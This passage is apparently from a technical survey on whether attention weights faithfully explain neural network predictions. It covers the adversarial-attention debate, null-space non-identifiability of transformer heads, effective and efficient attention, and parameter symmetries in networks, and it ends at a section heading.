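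To test whether the networks needed attention, they trained versions that gave every word equal weight. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the network finds.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
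| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On AG News, attention improved the score by 0.004. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets, concluding that they could not be used to settle the dispute because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST as a borderline case.

This is a reasonable way to choose datasets, but a network that could have done without attention may still depend on it once trained. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) compared the two cases. On IMDb, networks trained with equal weights lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, while those trained normally and then given equal weights lost 6.3.

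Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention weights vary without deliberate changes. They trained eight more networks for each dataset, each from a different random starting point, and compared their attention weights with the original network's. The weights hardly differed on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for these patients look less remarkable.

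That second result could equally count against attention as an explanation. If random initialisation determines which words an attention map highlights, a user has little reason to think those words explain the prediction.

The most direct response to Jain and Wallace is a test that trains an adversary, a second network that learns to match the first network's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. The adversary's weights come from one set of parameters that has to work for the whole dataset, rather than being picked separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained many adversaries, with different balances between the two aims. The table shows the best-performing ones with an average divergence above 0.4.

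| Dataset | F1 of adversary | Change in prediction (TVD) | Divergence of weights (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

So networks with quite different attention can make almost the same predictions. Part of the small difference in predictions has nothing to do with attention, because even an IMDb network trained only to imitate the original differed from it by 0.011. Pushing the attention weights further apart lowered F1 more on some datasets than on others. An adversary with a divergence of 0.615 still had an F1 of 0.905 on IMDb, but on Diabetes a divergence of 0.646 brought F1 down to 0.690. The patients with diabetes were again the hardest cases for the adversary.

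Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they argue that Jain and Wallace's method greatly exaggerates how easy. In one positive IMDb review, Jain and Wallace's search could move all the weight to a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread substantial weight over several words.

In the last test, attention weights from one network guided a simpler one. The simpler network works like Jain and Wallace's "average" encoder, except that it receives its weights from outside and cannot change them. If the weights mark useful words, they should help it. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared four sources of weights, again by F1:

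| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights guided the simple network better than the weights it learned for itself. On SST and IMDb, the adversary's weights were far worse than no guidance at all, but on Anemia they did as well as the original ones. According to Wiegreffe and Pinter, this is because most of the Anemia cases are positive and a few telling words identify them, so the adversary could not move as far from the original weights as it did elsewhere.

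The guide test shows that the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but not that the BiLSTM's own predictions depended on those words. The adversary was also bound to do somewhat badly, because its training rewarded it for avoiding the words that the original network had weighted, and those turned out to be the useful ones. Its weights may still correctly describe which vectors the adversary itself averaged. F1 in the guide test also depends on correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using to judge faithfulness, because an explanation should describe the model's mistakes as accurately as its successes.

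### What each side has to assume

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to two different premises. Jain and Wallace compare explanations of a single prediction, and their argument assumes that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. If so, two very different attention maps for the same text and output cannot both be faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the premise that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under that premise, an adversarial model that makes the same predictions with different attention maps would be evidence against attention as an explanation.

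Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse either premise, and the one about pairs of models is hard to believe as stated. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and always return the same result, and a correct description of how one works would be wrong for the other. The original network and its adversary might likewise make the same predictions in different ways, with each attention map accurate for its own network. The adversary therefore shows that predictions do not determine attention weights, but not that either network's map is unfaithful.

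Jain and Wallace's experiment supports a narrower conclusion than their title suggests, but that conclusion holds even though no network computed their weights. Disconnecting a part of a machine can show whether the machine runs without it, even if the machine would never disconnect the part by itself. Similarly, moving the weight from "waste" to "was" shows that, given the vectors the encoder had produced, the prediction did not require the weight to be on "waste". Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that this doesn't show that a map highlighting "was" would be an equally good explanation.

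Whether an explanation must be unique depends on what it is for. If a bank only has to give one sufficient reason for refusing a loan, it doesn't matter if there is another. But a doctor who wants to know what a diagnosis depended on can be misled by an attention map that leaves out half of the evidence. Jain and Wallace think a model should highlight all the plausible explanations when there are several, though they accept that others may be content with a sufficient one. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that requiring uniqueness makes sense for someone who wants to understand how the model connects inputs to outputs. They write that their results should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation".

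In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a later summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter warn against a single verdict on attention because their results differed by task and dataset. More recent work mostly retains the finding that different attention weights can give the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that a model's output does not uniquely identify its attention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) presents such findings as one reason researchers moved from displaying attention to changing individual heads and observing the effect.

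Developers can also train models to show misleading attention maps, which is a practical risk however one defines an explanation.

### Why shuffling often changes so little

Attention weights make no difference to an average of identical vectors. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* that recurrent encoders produce vectors pointing in somewhat similar directions. They measured conicity, the mean cosine similarity between each vector of a text and the average of all its vectors. Conicity is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction. The three vectors of "a dull film" have a conicity of 0.22. In ordinary recurrent networks, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions.

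They then trained networks with a penalty for high conicity. On IMDb, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy dropped only from 89.5 to 88.5 percent. Shuffling the weights now changed the outputs much more, and erasing the top-weighted vectors reversed decisions sooner. The share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6 to 3.1 percent.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, reached a similar conclusion by putting all the attention on one vector at a time and recording the prediction. In the three-word review, "film" alone gives a 0.622 probability of a positive review and "dull" alone gives 0.018, so the prediction depends heavily on which word gets the weight. In an ordinary BiLSTM trained on AG News, however, a single vector gave the correct label an average probability of 0.887, because most vectors contained enough information from the whole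 text to predict the label almost on their own.

To fix this, they penalised each vector for moving too far from its word's original vector. The table shows how far the networks' F1 scores (out of 100) fell when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the attention weights.

| Dataset | Loss, ordinary network | Loss, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| IMDb | 13.4 | 43.3 |

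With unshuffled weights, the penalty lowered these networks' scores by at most 1.2 points. On Diabetes, every change to the weights reduced F1 to 0, even without the penalty, which fits Jain and Wallace's exception. In a preliminary experiment, deeper networks were less sensitive to shuffling. On 20 Newsgroups, shuffling lowered the score of an ordinary one-layer network by 14.1 points and that of a two-layer network by 5.6, but did not lower that of a three-layer network.

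Tutek and Šnajder see a prediction's sensitivity to the attention weights as a point in favour of attention maps, since fewer alternative weights would then give the same prediction. But sensitivity alone doesn't guarantee that the highlighted words are the right ones, and Tutek and Šnajder don't claim that their remedy is sufficient. The improved results also come from specially trained networks, so they don't support maps from ordinary ones.

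They also doubt that the trained adversary is a good test. An adversary that has to copy every prediction also has to copy the original network's mistakes. This may push it towards the same patterns in the data, and so towards similar attention. And without knowing which words are relevant, one cannot tell whether a very different attention map is misleading or just another good explanation.

### Tasks with a second text

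Most of the dispute concerns networks that take a single text as input. Vashishth and colleagues also tested networks that answer questions about a passage, classify how two sentences are related, or translate. Shuffling the attention weights lowered the accuracy of the single-text classifiers by about 4 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell much further on the sentence pairs in SNLI, from 75.7 percent to 34.7, and on the CNN passage questions, from 63.4 percent to 8.6. In translation from English to German, the BLEU score on one dataset fell from 31.3 to 1.6.

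Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast between single-text classification and tasks with a second text by what the attention weights depend on. In a single-text classifier, the weight of a position depends only on that text, so attention works like a gate that lets some vectors through more than others. When there is a second text, such as a question or another sentence, the weights also depend on it. They conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning in these two-text tasks but not in single-text classification.

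The large drops don't fully support this. In the basic network they describe for sentence pairs, the output layer receives only the weighted average of one sentence's vectors. The other sentence can influence the answer only through the attention weights, and shuffling them destroys that information. SNLI has three possible answers, so 34.7 percent is about what guessing would achieve. The result shows that the network needs its attention weights, but they can be necessary without being readable as an explanation.

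People's judgements of the weights followed a similar pattern. Annotators saw predictions with original or shuffled weights and decided whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant. With shuffled weights on IMDb, the prediction was correct but the words were judged irrelevant in 74.5 percent of cases. On the bAbI questions, this happened in only 14.5 percent of cases, because shuffling had made most of the predictions wrong.

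Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled attention weights inside transformers, where each token's weights depend on the other tokens. This substantially reduced performance on all three kinds of task, including single-text classification. The small effects seen in recurrent classifiers therefore can't be assumed to hold for transformers.

### Do the weights follow the information?

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, examined the dispute using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If attention is informative, the vectors with the highest weights should have the most mutual information with the network's output.

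For each text, they ranked the vectors by attention weight. They then put the top-ranked vectors from all the test texts in one group, the second-ranked vectors in another, and so on. To estimate mutual information, they sorted the vectors into 50 to 200 clusters and calculated how much a vector's cluster revealed about the output. Finally, they compared the groups' ranking by mutual information with their ranking by attention, using a version of Kendall's τ that gives more importance to the top ranks.

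The agreement was strong (average τ = 0.92) for a BiLSTM with additive attention, the kind Wiegreffe and Pinter used, which computes scores with a small neural network. Averaged over three kinds of encoder, τ was 0.80 for additive attention and only 0.45 for dot-product attention. Agreement was also weaker where the attention weights were close to equal, so small differences in weight are not very informative.

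Wen and colleagues also tested whether the attention layer learns to find informative vectors or the encoder moves information to wherever the weight is. When they kept the encoder's vectors fixed and retrained the attention layer from scratch, τ stayed the same or rose slightly. When they fixed the attention weights and trained the rest of the network, τ fell on every dataset. This suggests that the attention layer learns to find informative vectors. Some agreement is expected anyway, because a vector with a large weight contributes more to the average from which the network computes its output.

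Wen and colleagues then repeated the measurement on adversaries trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. On the seven classification datasets, τ fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. They read this as a sign that attention is robust, but it also supports Jain and Wallace's claim that different attention weights can give the same prediction. On AG News, the adversary's weights had a divergence of 0.664 from the original network's, close to the maximum, while its predictions differed by only 0.009. Both networks gave high weights to informative vectors, but largely at different positions.

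Wen and colleagues note that their analysis connects the output only to the encoder's vectors, not to the input words. The analysis also pools vectors from the whole test set, so even a τ of 0.92 cannot establish that the map for any one review is faithful.

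## Why attention weights cannot be recovered from a layer's output

Jain and Wallace had to search for their alternative attention weights, which usually changed the prediction slightly. In a transformer with a long enough input, simple algebra is enough to find alternative weights that leave the output exactly the same.

Take an attention head with three tokens whose value vectors have a single component: 1, 2 and 3. With attention weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the head's output is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2. Now add 0.1 to the first and third weights and subtract 0.2 from the second. The weights still sum to 1, and the output is still 2, because 0.1 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0. Any multiple of (1, −2, 1) works in the same way until some weight reaches zero. In one direction this happens at (0, 1, 0), in the other at (0.5, 0, 0.5). (Softmax never gives exactly zero, so a real head can only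 come very close to these two.)

A head can therefore output 2 whether it puts all its weight on the middle token or none. Later layers receive only the output, so they would compute the same thing in either case.

### The proof

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, for every attention head, different attention weights can produce the same output once the input is long enough, so the weights cannot be recovered from the output.

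Let n be the number of tokens and d the length of a value vector. Multiply each token's value vector by the head's part of the layer's output matrix, and write the results as the n rows of a matrix T. If a is one token's row of attention weights, the head contributes aT to that token's new vector. The proof has four steps:

1. The value vectors have only d components, so the rank of T is at most d. This means that at most d of its rows are linearly independent, and the others are weighted sums of those.
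2. The vectors x with xT = 0 form the null space of T (strictly, its left null space). Its dimension is n minus the rank, so at least n − d. Adding such an x to a doesn't change the output.
3. The new weights must also sum to 1, so the components of x must sum to 0. This is one more equation, which leaves at least n − d − 1 free directions.
4. No weight may become negative. Softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough step in any free direction is allowed. The longest allowed step is the smallest value of a_i / (−x_i) among the tokens whose x_i is negative.

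In the example, n = 3 and d = 1, which gives one free direction, (1, −2, 1). The longest step is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3, and it leads to (0.5, 0, 0.5).

The number of free directions doesn't show how far the weights can move. With weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) on the same three values, the output is 1.03, and the only other weights that give this output lie between (0.97, 0.03, 0) and (0.985, 0, 0.015). An output so close to the lowest value is possible only if the first token has nearly all the weight. Brunner and colleagues also note that the free space can shrink to almost nothing when one token has nearly all the attention.

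For short inputs, the bound leaves no free directions. The review "a dull film" has three words and two-component vectors, so the bound is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. The network's averaged vector is (1.575, −0.601), and no other weights produce it. Swapping the weights of "a" and "film" preserved the prediction only because the output layer did not use the first component.

### How many free directions real models have

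Brunner and colleagues studied BERT, a transformer encoder that Google released in 2018. The value vectors in its base version have 64 components. Those in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, a current language model that accepts about a million tokens, have 128. Ten of that model's 70 layers attend to the whole preceding text, and the other 60 attend only to a sliding window of 128 tokens.

| Case | Tokens averaged | Length of value vector | Free directions, at least |
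|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, average sentence pair in the MRPC paraphrase dataset | 58 | 64 | 0 |
| BERT, average IMDb review | 179 | 64 | 114 |
| BERT, longest input | 512 | 64 | 447 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, full attention | 1,000,000 | 128 | 999,871 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, sliding window | 128 | 128 | 0 |

These numbers apply to one token's weights in one head. In a language model such as Xiaomi's, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the figure of 999,871 directions is for the last token of the text, and the first 129 tokens may have none.

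A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so alternative attention weights that leave a head's output unchanged also leave the layer's output unchanged. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that the separate heads' outputs also cannot be recovered from their sum. He counts 704 degrees of freedom lost per token in BERT's base version. But its 12 heads produce 12 × 64 = 768 numbers per token, and the output matrix maps these to another 768. If that matrix is invertible, anyone who knows it can recover every head's output. The argument works better for Xiaomi's model, whose 128 heads produce 16,384 numbers per token while the layer's output has only 6,144, so the output matrix cannot be inverted.

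### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. They project each row of the attention matrix A onto the null space of T and call the remainder effective attention:

A_effective = A − projection of A onto the null space of T

In the example, the null space contains every x with x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ = 0. Subtracting the attention weights' component in that space leaves a multiple of (1, 2, 3), which still gives an output of 2. The output of c(1, 2, 3) is c(1² + 2² + 3²) = 14c, so c = 1/7 and effective attention is (1/7, 2/7, 3/7).

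These numbers sum to 6/7 instead of 1 because the definition uses the null space from step 2 of the proof, without the condition on the sum. Effective attention can also contain negative numbers. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) points out that it can contain numbers above 1 as well.

The ranking also changes. The middle token had three times the attention weight of either neighbour, but the third token now ranks first, only because its value is 3. The weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) also give an effective attention of (1/7, 2/7, 3/7). In general, effective attention equals the head's output multiplied by the pseudoinverse of T, so one can compute it from the output and the value vectors without knowing the attention weights. It removes the part of the weights that cannot be recovered from the output, but what remains partly reflects the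 value vectors.

Effective attention can look quite different from raw attention. Brunner and colleagues compared the two on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The correlation was 1 for inputs shorter than 64 tokens, where the null space contains only the zero vector. Beyond that length, the correlation fell as inputs got longer.

The most visible change was in attention to the separator, a special token that BERT's users place after each sentence or passage. On average, raw attention to the separator has a large peak in BERT's middle layers. This peak disappears in effective attention, as does a similar peak for punctuation in the last layers. This fits the view of the separator as an attention sink, since a token whose value vector is zero always has zero effective attention.

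Sun and Marasović checked this on five language tasks, after fine-tuning BERT on each. They used a classifier to sort attention matrices by visual pattern, such as the vertical stripe that appears when most tokens attend to the same token, typically a separator. On a question-answering task, the share of matrices with a plain vertical pattern fell from 27.9 percent with raw attention to 5.1 percent with effective attention. The separator was no longer dominant on every task but one. However, the special token at the start of the input kept its attention. That token's weight had vanished in the single example that Brunner and colleagues examined closely, though they had warned against reading much into that example.

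Some of this effect may be artificial. On MRPC, the share of vertical patterns fell from 31.8 to 13.0 percent, although the average sentence pair there is short enough for effective and raw attention to be identical. One possible cause is padding, the blank tokens that bring inputs to a common length. They receive no attention, but they add rows to T and so enlarge the null space.

### Efficient attention

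Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, wanted a version of the weights that is unique and still resembles attention. Their efficient attention subtracts only the part of the weights that changes neither the output nor their sum. In the example, this removes the component along (1, −2, 1) and leaves (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which sums to 1 and gives an output of 2.

Brunner and colleagues had considered the same idea but set it aside because they saw no clear way to interpret the result. Efficient attention is the shortest vector whose entries sum to 1 and which produces the layer's output, so it spreads the weights as evenly as those two conditions allow.

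Efficient attention can be negative, so it is not always a true probability distribution. For example, raw weights of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) on the values 1, 2 and 3 give efficient attention of (0.758, 0.333, −0.092). Naim and Asher also claim that efficient attention is never negative, but their proof goes from n weights to n + 1 by treating n of the weights as if they satisfied the conditions on their own, and those n weights need not sum to 1.

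They ran three experiments on recurrent classifiers like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, using four of the datasets from the earlier debate. Replacing raw attention with efficient attention changed the predictions by a root-mean-square difference of only 0.02 to 0.03. A small difference was expected, since it would be zero in exact arithmetic.

They next compared the original networks with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries and described the differences in efficient attention as negligible. But by one of their distance measures, efficient attention differed by 0.15 to 0.70, while the predictions differed by 0.009 to 0.167. Two sets of weights are guaranteed to have equal efficient attention only if they average the same vectors into the same output.

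In the third experiment, replacing each weight α by 1 − α changed both efficient attention and the predictions. But for n tokens, the numbers 1 − α sum to n − 1, whereas attention weights sum to 1. In the three-token example, they would be (0.8, 0.4, 0.8) and give an output of 4. No set of attention weights could produce that output, because the values lie between 1 and 3.

Naim and Asher want the weights to be unique because they hold that if weights explain a prediction, different weights would have produced a different prediction. Raw attention fails this test because its weights can change along the free directions without changing the head's output. Efficient attention passes it for the head's output, but only because its definition removes the part of the weights that doesn't affect that output.

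Defining attention weights so that they are unique doesn't make them explanatory. Suppose again that two unknown numbers add up to 5. If we always report half the sum for each, we get a unique answer, 2.5 and 2.5, but it is wrong if the numbers were 2 and 3. Similarly, efficient attention gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for a head that put all its weight on the middle token, which is a worse description of what the head computed than the raw weights.

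### What queries and keys rule out

So far, any weights that preserve the output have counted as alternatives. But a head's queries and keys determine its scores, and the scores determine exactly one set of weights each time the model runs. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that Brunner and colleagues ignored this step, and that an alternative should count only if some queries and keys could produce it.

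How much this excludes depends on the keys. If the three tokens in the example have keys 1, 2 and 3, the same as their values, a query q gives the scores q, 2q and 3q. The output is then 2 only if q = 0, which makes the weights equal, so no query could produce (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). If the keys are instead 0, 1 and 0, a query of 1.10 gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Any other query also gives an output of 2, so changing the query alone can produce all the alternative weights.

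For longer inputs, the limit comes from the rank of the score matrix QKᵀ, which cannot exceed the dimension of the keys (the head dimension). Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, proved that if this dimension is at least the number of input tokens and the token vectors are linearly independent, suitable parameters can produce any matrix of positive attention weights. If the dimension is smaller, some matrices cannot be produced. This limit can matter in practice. According to *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025), transformers could not learn to solve regression problems given in their input unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the dimension of the data.

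Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether the rank limit rules out the alternative attention weights described in the null-space proof. They trained a small transformer on IMDb, took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and constructed 1,000 random alternatives for each review. Every alternative required a score matrix of rank above 64, the head's maximum.

Random alternatives are a weak test, though, since a random matrix nearly always has the highest possible rank. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't prove that there are no producible alternatives, and counting unknowns suggests that there are some. If keys and values both have length d, the queries and keys of n tokens contain 2·n·d numbers. Of these, d² + d don't affect the weights, because one can transform the queries and undo the change in the keys, or add the same vector to every key. Preserving the head's output for all n tokens imposes n·d conditions.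 That leaves d(n − d − 1) independent ways to vary the weights. For BERT with 128 tokens this is 4,032, half of the 8,064 that exist without the rank limit.

The same count also supports Bhardwaj and colleagues' claim that shorter keys make the weights more identifiable. If keys are at most half as long as value vectors, the count leaves no way to change the weights without changing the output, at any input length. Shorter keys didn't hurt their classifiers' accuracy, which on IMDb was 88.4 percent with keys of length 1 and 80.3 percent with the usual length of 64.

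They also tried the opposite remedy, lengthening the value vectors from 64 to 512 components. On IMDb reviews, this removed the null space for inputs of up to about 380 tokens, and accuracy with the usual keys rose to 87.7 percent. These were small networks with a single encoder layer, so the results may not carry over to large models. A developer who wants identifiable weights also has to design the model for them from the start.

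### What other information can reveal

Someone who knows all of a model's parameters can recover the attention weights indirectly. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard language model, different prompts almost surely lead to different final vectors at the last token. They also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. The vector therefore identifies the prompt, and running the model on that prompt reproduces every attention weight. It also reproduces every other number the network computes, so the fact that attention weights can be recovered this way is no special reason to explain a prediction by them.

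Observing outputs for many inputs can also distinguish between sets of weights that give the same output on one input. In the example, suppose the third token supplies the query and we delete the first token. The scores of the remaining tokens don't change, so their weights keep the same ratio and are rescaled to sum to 1. If the original weights were (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 2.25. If the original weights were all equal, the output is 2.5, although both sets of weights gave the same output on the full input.

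*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general method for a single head. When the input is one token, its weight is 1, so the output reveals its value. With two tokens, the output reveals how the weight is split between them, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two weights is the difference between the tokens' scores. If token vectors have D components, D² + D well-chosen inputs are enough to calculate the scores, and hence the weights, for any input.

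If two heads have identical scores, the output depends only on the sum of their values. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) showed that once such duplicates are merged, the heads can be recovered, except for their order.

The null-space proof concerns the output for a single input, so these results don't contradict it. They apply to models with one attention layer and assume that the observer can feed in any vectors, not just those of real words. Even then, the observer can recover only the product of the query and key matrices from the outputs. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so the observer can't determine which pair produced the attention weights.

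## Why a network's parameters are not unique

As with query and key matrices, different parameters can compute exactly the same function in almost any neural network. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, gives this as a reason to explain a language model by matching its predictions to training examples instead of interpreting its parameters, which can number in the billions. But some equivalent sets of parameters differ only in trivial ways, and such differences do little to prevent interpretation.

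### Reordering, flipping and rescaling units

A hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (the bias), applies an activation function, and passes the result on through an output weight. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units that use the function tanh:

f(x) = 2 tanh(x + 1) + 3 tanh(4x)

Swapping the two terms exchanges all the parameters of the two units but doesn't change the function. Changing the sign of all three of a unit's parameters doesn't change it either, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For example, 2 tanh(x + 1) equals −2 tanh(−x − 1). Two orders and four combinations of signs make 8 equivalent settings. A layer of ten tanh units has 10! × 2¹⁰ = 3,715,891,200 equivalent settings.

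ReLU units, which output z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, have infinitely many. Multiplying z by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, and a smaller output weight can undo this:

6 max(0, x − 1) = 3 max(0, 2x − 2) = 0.6 max(0, 10x − 10)

The weight on x is 1, 2 or 10 here, so its size alone reveals nothing about how much the network depends on x.

Weihs and Jastrow (2020) write in *Class Prediction by Prediction Intervals for Neural Nets* that "non-identifiability obviously leads to non-interpretability". That is fair for a single coefficient, but not for a whole unit. The 3.7 billion settings of the tanh layer differ only in the order and signs of the same ten units. A researcher who finds a unit that responds to negative words in one setting would find it in all the others.

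### When no other changes are possible

Hwang and Ding proved in 1997 that reordering units and flipping their signs are the only changes that preserve the function of a network with one layer of logistic units, provided that no unit is redundant. Flipping a unit's signs also requires adding its old output weight to the network's overall constant, because the logistic function σ satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Hwang and Ding wanted to compute prediction intervals, and these symmetries don't interfere with that because every equivalent setting makes the same prediction.

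Weihs and Jastrow restate the theorem and list three kinds of redundancy. A unit's output weight may be zero, its input weights may all be zero, or two units may have the same input weights and bias, up to sign. In 2 tanh(x) + 3 tanh(x), for example, only the sum of the output weights matters, so weights of 1 and 4 would give the same function.

*Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) states that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden units and differ only in the order and signs of those units. For deep tanh networks, Fefferman gave conditions in 1994 under which the function determines the architecture and the parameters, apart from the same changes of order and sign.

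A ReLU network's function consists of straight pieces, which meet in a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. For example, the graph of 3 max(0, 2x − 2) is flat up to x = 1 and then rises with a slope of 6. We can tell from the output that the unit switches on at 1 and that its two weights multiply to 6, but not that they are 2 and 3. In *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023) use such kinks to work through a deep network one layer at a time. They give conditions under which the outputs on a region of inputs determine every parameter, up to reordering and positive rescaling.

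Different parameters can also give the same function when the kinks of two units cancel. The function x equals both max(0, x) − max(0, −x) and 1 + max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x). Both units switch at 0 in the first version and at 1 in the second, but the output is the same straight line. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four ways that symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling can arise. It also proves that a non-negligible part of the possible parameter settings has no such extra symmetries if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) finds that identifiable settings exist whenever the input and hidden layers are all at least two wide.

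These results guarantee that identifiable settings exist, but not that training will reach one. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), researchers have fully classified the symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer but have no general description for deeper networks.

### Queries and keys

In an attention head, the free choice is a matrix. Let M be any invertible matrix with d rows and columns, where d is the length of a query or key. Replace W_Q by W_Q M, and W_K by W_K M⁻ᵀ, where M⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of M. The product of queries and keys stays the same:

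(XW_Q M)(XW_K M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = XW_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ Xᵀ = QKᵀ

For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 2) have a dot product of 7. If M has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the query becomes (1, 3) and the key becomes (1, 2), and their dot product is still 7. Since the scores don't change, the attention weights don't either, and *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) notes that all later outputs also stay the same.

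*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts d² unidentified degrees of freedom per head, one for each entry of M. Each head in BERT-base has 98,304 query and key weights, while M has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, about 4 percent as many. M can change all of the weights, so this small percentage doesn't make the other 96 percent individually meaningful. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that heads sharing one key matrix, as in grouped-query attention, must also share one M. A similar exchange is possible between a head's value matrix and its part of the output matrix.

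Many current language models use rotary position encoding, which leaves fewer choices of M. It groups the components of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. This puts a rotation R, which depends on the distance between the two tokens, between the query and key matrices in the score. After the replacement, the score contains W_Q M R M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, so M cancels only if MR = RM.

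The M in the example fails this test. If the encoding rotates the query clockwise by 90 degrees, the original query becomes (2, −1) and its score falls from 7 to 4. The altered query becomes (3, −1) and its score falls from 7 to 1. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, apart from exceptional parameter values, M can only rotate and rescale each plane. This takes two numbers per plane, so for queries of length 128, M has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384.

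With or without rotary encoding, an allowed M changes the parameters but not the attention weights, so non-unique parameters don't by themselves make attention maps non-unique. Tran and colleagues restate an earlier theorem about single attention layers. If two layers give the same output for every possible input, their matrices have full rank, and no two heads within a layer have the same product W_Q W_Kᵀ, then the layers differ only in the order of their heads and in such invertible matrices. They therefore have the same attention maps once their heads are matched.

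*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) lists the identifiability of deep non-linear attention models, such as whole transformers, as an open problem.

### Networks that only predict alike

Two networks trained separately may make similar predictions even if no exact symmetry turns one into the other. The theorems above assume that the networks agree exactly over a whole region of inputs, and near agreement is not enough. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that the outputs of a sequence of networks can approach zero while their parameters, in every equivalent form, grow without limit.

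Tran and colleagues tested whether separately trained transformers are the same apart from these symmetries. They reordered the heads of one model to fit the other, looked for the matrices that best aligned each pair of heads, and mixed the two models' parameters in varying proportions. If the models differed only by symmetries, the mixtures should work about as well as the models themselves.

This worked when the models differed only in a retrained first attention layer. In six-layer models, reordering the heads alone left 62 to 91 percent of the extra error that mixing caused without alignment. Finding the right matrices as well reduced this to 7 to 11 percent. When Tran and colleagues retrained entire models, however, the mixtures worked only for small datasets. The mixtures failed on ImageNet and three large text collections, despite an extensive search over head orders and random seeds.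 The large models may compute in different ways, but Tran and colleagues cannot rule out that the method missed the right alignment.

Two networks can compute the same function through different intermediate steps. For example, XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One network can compute it as "a or b, but not both", with OR and AND as intermediate steps, and another can compute it as "a without b, or b without a". Both methods give the right answer for all four input pairs, but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other.

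### Thousands of explanations for one small network

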